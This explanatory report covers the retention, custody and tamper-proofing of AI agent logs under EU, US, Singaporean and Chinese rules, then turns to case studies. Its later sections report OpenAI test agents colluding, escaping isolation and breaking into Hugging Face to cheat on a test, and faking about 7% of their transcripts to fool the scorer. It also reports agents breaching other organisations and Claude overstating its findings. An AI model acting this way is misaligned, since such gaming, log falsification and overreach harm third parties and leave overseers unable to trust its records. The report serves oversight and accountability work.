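In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a report by Isabel Barberá on the privacy risks of large language models. The report covers agents and explains how to assess and reduce the risks. The EDPB commissioned it from an outside expert, so it doesn't have the same standing as the board's own guidelines.

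In its 2021 recommendation on logging, CNIL generally considers six months to a year a suitable retention period for records of who accessed or changed data in a computer system. The recommendation covers security logs rather than the text of an agent's work, but its six-month lower limit matches the AI Act's minimum.

### Do the two laws conflict over the payment?

For the misdirected payment, there is no direct conflict, because neither agent is high-risk and the AI Act requires no log. The employer still has to comply with the GDPR, and different parts of the record raise different questions:

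| Record | Reason to keep it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and bank transfer | Bookkeeping law, usually for years | Little; the employer has to keep them anyway |
| Agent, version, permission and approval | Investigating errors and misuse | Necessary detail; a fixed deletion date |
| Code for the employee | Finding who gave the instruction | Separate key; no use for rating staff without a new legal assessment |
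| Employee's messages and the agents' reasoning | Finding where the wrong number came from | A short period and few readers |
| The same text after the supplier complains | Settling the dispute | Only this run, until the dispute ends |

The supplier's account number usually isn't personal data if the supplier is a limited company. A sole trader's number is personal data, but the employer already has good reason to hold it. The employee's messages are more sensitive because they may contain unrelated remarks that she never expected anyone in accounts to read.

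Keeping the complete text for 30 days, and longer for the disputed run, seems reasonable under the GDPR. Keeping every employee's messages for a year in case another supplier complains would be much harder to justify.

If the same assistant ranks job applicants, it is high-risk, and the AI Act requires its logs to be kept for at least six months. Articles 19 and 26(6) both make an exception where other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The logs must record events, but they needn't include the full text of each application. An employer could record the model version, the ranking, the criteria and any human decision for six months, and keep the applications in the recruitment system under separate deletion rules. It could even have a zero-retention contract for prompts, as long as it keeps the event log.

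It is less clear when data protection law "provides otherwise". The GDPR sets no fixed retention period that could replace the six months. The Italian 21-day limit comes from advice on email metadata, and a court might not let it override a minimum in an EU regulation. The courts will probably have to settle this after the duties apply. Until then, an employer can reduce the risk by keeping the high-risk log separate from its general telemetry, so that the longer period applies only to that log.

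Retention rules can also conflict over harms that emerge slowly. Under the draft European standard, companies would keep logs until somebody can identify an irreversible harm, while storage limitation requires them to delete logs once the purpose for keeping them has ended. Companies can comply with both, because detecting such harm is a valid purpose. But a company could use the same reasoning to keep everything, since biased decisions may always turn up later. It would have a better case if it kept only the fields needed to detect the bias.

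### When a court stops the deletion

During a lawsuit, a court can also order a company to keep data that its retention policy would delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. OpenAI normally deleted chats within 30 days of a user's request. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users requested their deletion or privacy laws required it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

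The order affected people outside the dispute. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about a divorce and then deleted the chat could no longer rely on OpenAI to erase it. According to OpenAI, the order didn't cover its Enterprise and Edu products or business customers with zero data retention, for whom it had no stored text to preserve.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and the court confirmed this in October. But OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order, and the logs of accounts the newspapers had identified.

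The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing information that identified users. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in January 2026. He considered the users' privacy interests but found that the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected them sufficiently. He also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily sent their chats to OpenAI.

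That last argument would be weaker for agent logs, because an agent may have read emails from people who never sent anything to the vendor. Removing names would protect these people only partly, as the test with invented medical chats suggests.

In the payment case, then, neither the employer nor the employee can treat 30 days as a guarantee. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence even before a court orders it to. The GDPR also makes an exception to erasure for legal claims. Storing data separately by run, user and type lets an organisation preserve only the relevant records, when it might otherwise have to preserve everything.

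### Singapore and China

Singapore has voluntary guidance specifically for AI agents but doesn't impose a retention period. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, making people accountable for it, and monitoring it after release, with priority for risky actions such as financial transactions. A company that followed it would therefore give vendor B's finance agent more attention than the EU's high-risk rules would require.

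China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, whether or not the system is an agent. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services prohibit providers from collecting unnecessary personal data or unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that identify a user. A Chinese provider therefore has to keep enough to meet the six-month rule without treating that rule as permission to store every identifiable prompt. European providers face much the same problem, but in China it applies to ordinary services as well as high-risk ones.

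## Who should hold the records, and how can others trust them?

In the payment case, the law leaves the records with the companies that made them. Vendor A, vendor B, the bank and the employer may each have caused the loss or have to pay for it, so each holds evidence that others could use against it. Giving the records to an organisation with no stake in the dispute would avoid this conflict of interest, but then one more organisation could misuse or lose them.

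### Four possible custodians

| Custodian | What it can see | Reason to hide or misuse records | Harm if thieves get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Everything its own agent did, for all its customers | A fault may cost it customers and compensation; it could use customers' text to develop products | Text from many customers at once |
| Employer | Runs from all its vendors, as far as they export them | It may have set the limits that allowed the mistake; it could use the records to rate staff | The work of its staff, and data about people they deal with |
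| Independent body | Whatever companies send it | It has no stake in the payment but may depend on the companies for funding | Joined records from many companies |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Other parts of government may want the records for other purposes | Joined records from a whole industry |

A vendor has the most detailed records and the strongest reason to keep quiet about a fault in its agent. If good records mainly help people sue the company that kept them, companies will keep fewer. Chan and colleagues suggest reversing this incentive for people who run their own agents by counting compliance with visibility measures in their favour when deciding whether they are liable. The same approach could apply to vendors.

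The employer is the natural choice to combine the metadata because it has a contract with both vendors. But it can't see that the same forged invoice reached 50 other companies. An independent body or a regulator could, if all 50 sent their records. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of other applications, and that none of them can see all the signs.

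Custody can also be split. The employer might hold the metadata, the vendors the text, and a third party the key that turns codes back into names. Shah and Kathrotia cite a paper by He and colleagues on a Chinese national system for identifying agents, in which two public agencies hold separate records, so anyone who wants to find an agent's owner has to compel both. Shah and Kathrotia mention the system as a way to hold owners accountable, but the split would protect people from a thief better than from a government that controls both agencies.

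### Concentrated power and data trusts

Chan and colleagues worry that agents make people easier to monitor. Someone who books a trip, moves money and writes to a lawyer used to leave records with three different companies. If an agent does all this, its deployer can see all of it, and a government can get the records from that deployer. Compute providers raise the same concern because a handful of them dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

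Rules meant to improve oversight could make this worse. If banks accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers, even ones that logged far too much. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring identifiers only for certain risky tools, and funding free software that lets people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. They base this on the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.

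They also propose data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. They don't work out a design, but an employer's version might have trustees elected by its staff. The security team would run the database, and the personnel department could use it only if the trustees agreed. That would address employers collecting telemetry for security and later using it to rate people.

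A trust like this would have weaknesses. The supplier and the people whose emails the agents read don't elect the trustees, although their data are in the records too. Trustees might also take a week to approve a request while an agent is still paying the wrong accounts, so they would need an emergency procedure with a review afterwards. And a court could overrule them, as one overruled ChatGPT users when it ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations they had deleted.

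### How much each party may see

Whoever holds the records, other people will need access to some of them. Chan and colleagues describe access by its granularity and quantity. Granularity is the amount of detail: aggregated (only totals and other statistics), de-identified (individual records without names) or identifiable. Quantity is the number of records: all of them, those that match an approved search, or particular records that someone requests with a compelling reason. Each party should get only the detail and the records it needs for its legitimate purpose.

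In the payment case, that might mean:

| Who and why | Granularity | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, to try to recall the transfer | Identifiable | The record of this payment, on request |
| Bank, to find out how often agents pay the wrong account | Aggregated | Monthly totals for each vendor |
| Employer, for everyday monitoring | De-identified | All its own runs |
| Employer, after the supplier complains | Identifiable | Task T-7731, on request |
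| Investigator, to find where the number changed | Identifiable | Task T-7731 at both vendors and the bank |
| Investigator, to find other victims | De-identified | An approved search for payments to the same account |

The bank needs much less information than the investigator, because it already knows the payee and the amount and can try to recall the money without reading the employee's conversation with the assistant. The investigator's search for other victims is the most sensitive use of the records, because it covers companies not involved in the dispute. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third party could approve access to identifiable records, and that third party could also approve this search.

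The two dimensions don't distinguish metadata from content. A de-identified record could contain a whole email with the name removed, and the email might still reveal who wrote it. So a permission should also specify whether it includes text. In the table, only the investigator who traces the number needs text from both vendors.

Limits on quantity can also fail if someone makes many small searches. Thirteen yes-or-no questions can be enough to single out one of 5,000 employees. For example, someone could ask how many runs came from one office, then how many of those began before 6 a.m., and so on. The custodian should log the searches too, and refuse to answer when very few people match.

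### A precedent from share trading

The fullest precedent for pooling records from rival firms is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers orders for US shares and options. A broker can send a customer's order to another broker or an exchange, split it up, or combine it with others. For decades, regulators reconstructed these steps by requesting records from each firm, first on blue paper forms and later through a system called "electronic blue sheets". That system covers only completed trades, so it contains little evidence of traders who mislead the market by placing orders and then cancelling them.

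Exchanges and brokers' organisations built further audit trails from 1996 onwards, but none covered the whole market. *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes combining them as slow and prone to error. Some trails couldn't be matched because they had no suitable field in common. The SEC proposed a single trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, and required it in 2012. The exchanges didn't report that it was complete until July 2024.

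The CAT links orders by what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". Each firm gives an order its own identifier and reports when it received the order and where it sent it. A central database connects each sending report with the matching receiving report, and then gives the whole chain one number. Applied to the payment, with invented identifiers, this would look as follows:

| Company | Received | Sent |
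|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | Employee's request | Message M-31 to vendor B |
| Vendor B | Message M-31 | Request P-88 to the bank |
| Bank | Request P-88 | The transfer |

M-31 and P-88 each appear twice, so the database can connect all three companies' records. OpenTelemetry's method needs every company to pass on the same trace identifier. With a daisy chain, vendor B could drop vendor A's identifier and keep its own, as long as it recorded which incoming message led to which outgoing request.

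### What the trail cost

In 2016, the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. One reason is that the CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year.

The budget for 2026 is about 156 million dollars, after a series of savings. According to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026), one amendment lets the operators delete all data older than three years. It also lets them stop producing a provisional set of links before the final one, unless a regulator requests the provisional set.

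Even the 2025 budget comes to only about 1.60 dollars per million events at the 2024 volume. At that price, a company with a million agent runs a day and 20 records per run would pay about 32 dollars a day. A new system for agents would be much smaller and so more expensive per record, and it would have to handle less uniform data. But agreeing on who runs the pool and what goes into it is probably a bigger obstacle than storing short metadata records.

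The exchanges own and run the CAT jointly with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and each member has a vote. Critics argue that this favours groups that own several exchanges, as Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports. On the SEC's April 2026 list, exchanges with Cboe, Nasdaq or NYSE in their names make up 17 of the 27 members. If AI vendors ran a shared database on the same terms, a vendor could gain votes by setting up subsidiaries.

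On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and paying for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the proposal would limit use of the data to authorised regulatory staff and require firms to keep their own records for at least three years. SIFMA, a trade body for the securities industry, had asked for the change. Its *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the current arrangement for "insular decision making" and large cost overruns. In this case, an industry prefers a regulator as custodian to a body that some of its own members run, though the reason may be who pays as much as who is trustworthy.

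### How the names came out

The original plan required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and account numbers. The system always stored these details apart from the trades. Critics still objected that a single break-in could expose a very large number of investors, and that the government would collect the trades of people not suspected of anything.

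The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020, it let brokers stop reporting social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. Brokers now turn each social security number into a code, and a separate part of the CAT turns that into a second code, which the broker doesn't know. In February 2025, the SEC also let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most US individuals. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) extended this to foreign customers and companies in January 2026, and provided for deleting the personal details already in the database.

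Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers and exchanges, because the second code stays the same. To find out who the customer is, they have to contact a broker that reported the trades. The SEC originally considered it important to have names at hand so that regulators could identify suspects quickly. By 2025 it had concluded that this benefit no longer justified the risk, partly because attackers had become more sophisticated and regulators could get the names fairly efficiently from brokers.

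This is good evidence that a central database of agent telemetry can work without names, but only if someone else reliably keeps them. Brokers are required to know who their customers are, while an AI vendor may have only a login and may delete it after 30 days.

### Where the analogy fails

An order in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) goes through a few standard events, such as routing, execution and cancellation, but agents can call thousands of different tools, and two vendors may not agree on what counts as one tool call. The CAT's records also contain most of what a regulator needs to detect a suspicious pattern of orders. A similar pool of agent metadata would show a payment to the wrong account as successful, because the account number is content, which the metadata excludes.

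The CAT covers firms that need a licence, and the SEC can require them to report. No regulator has that power over everyone who runs agents. An employee can use an agent on a private laptop without telling anybody, so a pool of agent records would have much larger gaps than the CAT.

Agent records are also more intimate than records of share trades, which reveal how a person invests. If a code links the records of someone's agent, they may reveal visits to a clinic, an application for a new job and a dispute with a landlord. Removing the name protects the person less, because the records contain many more facts that could identify them.

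A central database makes the most sense when harm is visible only in records from several firms, as it is with market manipulation and would be with collusion between pricing agents. But most failures involve one task and two or three companies, and for these the older request system seems a better model. Vendors would keep records in a common format for a fixed period and hand over those for a particular task when someone with a good reason requests them. The SEC's experience suggests that this works only if the records share identifiers, which companies would have to agree on beforehand.

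As a middle course, a financial regulator could register only the companies whose agents move large sums, and exempt those whose agents only do tasks like booking meetings. US rules for large traders work similarly. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares, or 20 million dollars' worth, in a day has to register with the SEC and give their brokers the identification number it assigns.

### Logs that reveal tampering

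If vendors keep their own logs, an investigator needs some assurance that nobody has edited them since the payment. A tamper-evident log provides this with hashes, the short fingerprints that change completely if the data change at all. The simplest form is a hash chain. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)*

Here, *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, || means joining the two end to end, and *H* is the hash function. If vendor B changed its third record, the third hash and every later one would no longer match.

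But vendor B could recalculate all of those hashes. An ordinary computer could do this for a million short records in about a tenth of a second, assuming it computes 10 million hashes a second. The chain therefore proves little if the company that might cheat holds the only copy. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model for their hash-chained log explicitly excludes an operator who can rewrite the store.

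One remedy is for vendor B to send the latest hash to someone else, which could be the employer, every hour. When the supplier complains three weeks later, the employer can recalculate the chain from vendor B's records and check whether it produces the hash from 3 March. If it doesn't, someone has changed the records or the hash. Vendor B could still alter a record before sending the next hash, but it would have to know about the mistake within that hour.

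The hash is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the records, so an independent body could hold hashes from hundreds of companies without holding anybody's emails. A thief who broke in would gain almost nothing. The body could also publish the hashes, which would stop a vendor from showing one version of its log to the employer and another to a court.

The technique takes little computing time. In the test by Shah and Kathrotia, most kinds of record took between 12 and 22 millionths of a second to check and write, and the slowest took 82. They also describe the Agent Flight Recorder, a system by Bindschaedler and colleagues that can post its hashes to a public ledger. In tests with artificial data, the system detected edited, deleted and reordered entries. These tests don't show how well the method works in a company's everyday operation.

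Removing a record to delete personal data would break the chain that makes tampering evident. Companies can avoid this by putting only a keyed hash of the text in the record. When vendor B deletes the employee's messages after 30 days, the hash stays in the record and the chain remains intact.

### Proving one entry among a million

To check one entry against a lodged hash, an investigator also needs every later record in the chain, and these may belong to vendor B's other customers. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. With four records:

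```
                root = H(h12 || h34)
               /                    \
     h12 = H(h1 || h2)        h34 = H(h3 || h4)
        /        \               /        \
   h1 = H(r1)  h2 = H(r2)   h3 = H(r3)  h4 = H(r4)
```

To prove that *r3* is in the log, vendor B hands over *r3*, *h4* and *h12*. The investigator calculates *h3* from the record, combines it with *h4* to get *h34*, and combines that with *h12* to get the root. If the result matches the root that vendor B lodged on the day, the record is genuine. The investigator learns nothing about the contents of the other three records.

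Proving that one record belongs to a log of four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 records therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Vendor B could send this proof to the bank with the record of the disputed payment and disclose nothing else.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Both methods protect only what went into the log. If vendor B's software never recorded the supplier lookup, or vendor B left it out on purpose, the chain and the tree would still be consistent. For example, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot let it use a file without naming it in the audit log, and a hash chain would have preserved the incomplete entry.

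Agents or attackers may also corrupt a log before anyone lodges its hash. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the software around the agent write the records to a store that the agent can't change. They concede that an attacker could still steer the agent towards an action that the software doesn't log, or flood the log with events.

The best way to find missing entries is to compare the log with one that somebody else keeps. Suppose vendor B's log for March contains 304 payments for the employer, while the bank counts 305 from the service account that only the finance agent uses. The employer can identify the missing payment by comparing transfer numbers. It can also compare the vendors' logs with each other, since every delegation that vendor A sent to vendor B should appear in vendor B's log as a received request.

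This comparison depends on the companies having different interests and different software. If vendor A and vendor B use the same faulty logging library, both may fail to record the same step. The comparison also can't check actions that only one company records, such as an agent reading a file in its own vendor's storage.

### What auditors and outside evaluators may see

The SEC can legally demand the books and records of brokers and exchanges. In 2026, few people who oversee AI agents have anything comparable:

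| Who | What they may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU authorities, under the AI Act | Logs of a high-risk system, on a reasoned request | Starts in December 2027 for most such systems; only logs the provider controls |
| Data protection authorities, under the GDPR | Any personal data they need for an investigation | They investigate data protection, not whether an agent works |
| People in the records, under the GDPR | A copy of their own data | They have to know that the records exist |
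| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | Covers only developers of the most advanced models |
| Private auditors and evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to | The company chooses |

The AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help. This helps with testing vendor A's model, but the provision doesn't mention logs of customers' runs.

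Incident reports give authorities a narrower view than logs do. Article 73 of the AI Act covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days in other cases. Because these rules apply only once harm has occurred, they don't require companies to report near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a hospital's records.

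California's law SB 53 goes slightly further. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, even before anybody is hurt, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The normal deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. California's report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, so the authority wouldn't automatically get the agent's log.

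The misdirected payment is far too small for any of these laws to apply. Nobody outside the companies involved would have a right to inspect the records of it unless the employee or a data protection authority requested her personal data, or the dispute went to court.

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to see its records. The three groups that studied the use of Claude in spring 2026 worked with a tool that produces summaries of many conversations, which Chan and colleagues call aggregated access. METR has reviewed logs of OpenAI's agents, which give a much closer view of individual runs. In both cases, the company decided whether to open its records and on what terms.

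An employer could address this in its own contracts by requiring each vendor to lodge a root hash every day and to let an independent auditor inspect entries that the auditor picks at random. Because the vendor lodges the root first, it can't tidy up the chosen entries afterwards. If the auditor checks 59 random entries and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all entries are faulty. To find missing entries as well, the auditor should draw part of the sample from the bank's list of payments and look for each payment in vendor B's log.

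## How have agent logs been used for accountability?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The break-in is probably the best-documented case in which people used agent logs to find out what went wrong. As with the misdirected payment, different companies held different parts of the evidence.

Logs can show what agents did during an event and sometimes why, but holding a company accountable also requires someone with the power to demand evidence and impose consequences. By mid-November 2026, investigators had explained much of the attack, but no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

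### Hugging Face notices an intruder

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many of them exchanged messages and got online, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The attack began on a Saturday, so the old alerts may have worked less well at weekends.

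Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. An organisation that wants AI to read its logs after an incident should test beforehand whether its chosen model will do so.

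According to a Hugging Face technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used during the attack. Hugging Face therefore relied heavily on records that the attackers had left behind and that a more careful attacker might have deleted.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it still didn't know which model had powered the agents. It reported the break-in to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker.

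### OpenAI learns that the agents are its own

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. By its own account, its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
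| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed | They found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement | The next day, they asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data as a customer was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | They investigated, and soon stopped the ExploitGym tests |
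| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | They contacted Hugging Face |

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that the agents had used.

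The two companies had no shared trace identifier, so the credentials served to link their records. Matching credentials are much better evidence than matching times, because two companies are very unlikely to hold the same long random string by coincidence. For the same reason, the companies could have compared hashes of the credentials without showing each other a working login. OpenAI might have made the connection sooner if it had compared server names with Hugging Face on 17 July, though Hugging Face may not have found the name by then.

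OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began. It lost more time before the attack, which began two weeks after the alert on 27 June. The on-call staff had enough information to identify both the test and the message board, so more detailed logs would probably have made little difference. The failure was the decision to let the test continue, and the report adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board was significant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

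### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test solutions. An employee who co-wrote the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, had access to the agents' reasoning traces and messages for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded instead that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

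An agent searching for files about the test looks much the same in either case. But someone who accepted Hugging Face's explanation might respond by protecting the answers better, which wouldn't stop agents that already had them.

OpenAI's records also helped to explain why the agents turned to cheating. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many of these unsolved tasks were probably impossible. In the framework by Ezell and colleagues, a task's impossibility is a contextual factor, because it is specific to that task.

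OpenAI also found a system factor when it searched the reasoning traces from earlier training. According to OpenAI, the main model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around a broken task, and it probed its surroundings more often as training went on. METR didn't examine the training, so OpenAI is the public's only source for this part of the explanation.

### METR's review

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their first set of about 285 transcripts contained runs that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. This sample is useful for studying the attack, but it can't show how many agents saw the message board and didn't take part.

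On the third visit, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board. These transcripts, which overlapped with the first set, let them work out what share of the agents took part in the attack. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents (58%) took part. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

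To check whether they had all the relevant transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, so they estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times for each run. With hundreds of agents working in parallel, nobody can tell which agents influenced which without knowing the order of events. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps in the time available, so they estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

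Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, an attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the AI analysts had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.

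OpenAI also had considerable control over the review:

| Part of the review | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI, which asked for one of them |
| Data | OpenAI supplied it; the researchers could ask for more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning |
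| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about 400,000 dollars |

The published report states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The researchers also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

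None of the seven questions concerned OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the alerts or its plans to prevent a repeat. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI was careless. METR had earlier proposed a broader kind of investigation. The Decoder reports that such an investigation would also trace misbehaviour back to training and could take weeks or months.

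Privacy was also less of a problem than it would be in most companies. These were test agents without customers, so OpenAI could share more than a thousand unredacted transcripts without revealing its users' emails or questions. If an office assistant caused a similar incident, its transcripts would be full of users' emails and questions.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so some tried to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. These cases were small, obvious tests of the method. The researchers saw no agent succeed in changing older entries, but couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained control of more of OpenAI's systems before the company copied the message board on 20 July.

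A hash chain wouldn't have detected the false commands, because they were false when the software recorded them. The researchers could recognise the false commands partly because the agents wrote openly about the deception in their reasoning. Reasoning traces are often less reliable than records of actions, but in this case they were more accurate. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been open because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, which left them little reason to disguise it.

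OpenAI's report describes the same kind of behaviour but states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, though the two reports may refer to different runs or different copies of the logs. The METR team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't ask about the discrepancy.

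### Incidents that took months to come out

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

OpenAI had the agent's records and the government had the portal's, so either could have noticed the incident. But an agent can look like any other visitor to a website unless it carries an identifier. The METR review couldn't have found the incident, because the review period set by OpenAI began eight days after it. The table of events in OpenAI's August report, which covers the run-up to the Hugging Face attack, has no entry for the day of the incident.

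Some of the 84 days passed because nobody had noticed the access, and logs and monitoring can help people notice sooner. But between 10 and 40 of those days, depending on the exact date in August, passed after OpenAI knew. An agent's log can't show the reason for that delay, though members of parliament can ask the company directly.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened during wrongly configured tests going back to April, so Anthropic took at least three months to disclose the earliest one. Anthropic held the agents' records and decided what to publish, so this is mainly the company's own account, though the three organisations could compare it with their own logs. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking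 risks* (2026) mentions that Meta has also reported its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, publicly reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cyber tests, so at most about 16% of the runs contained one. Because AISI ran the tests, it held the records itself and didn't need a developer's permission to look for problems. It also has no product to protect.

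AISI's figures also include the number of runs, which most disclosures leave out. Three break-ins in 100 tests would be more alarming than three in a million. But a rate from tests that invite a model to hack doesn't apply to an office assistant that pays invoices.

### Logs used against an attacker

The same kind of record can expose people who misuse an agent. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on GTG-1002, its name for a group that had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It then banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, and worked with the authorities.

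According to Anthropic, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, making thousands of requests at a pace no human team could match. Metadata shows that pace, but the attackers' purpose was harder to detect because they had divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless separately, and had told Claude that it was working for a security company. Someone had to read the content and connect the tasks to see the attack. A provider that stored no content could have noticed the unusual pace but would have struggled to reconstruct the operation afterwards.

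The logs also showed that Claude's own reports were sometimes wrong. It sometimes claimed that credentials it had found worked when they didn't, or presented public information as secret. An investigator who read only its summaries would have overestimated the damage.

Outsiders could check little of this. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, but the report didn't include the technical details, such as network addresses, that other companies would need to search their own logs for the same attackers. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, and recommended it in the report. The attackers lost their accounts, but the report identified no individual who could be held accountable for the campaign.

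### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

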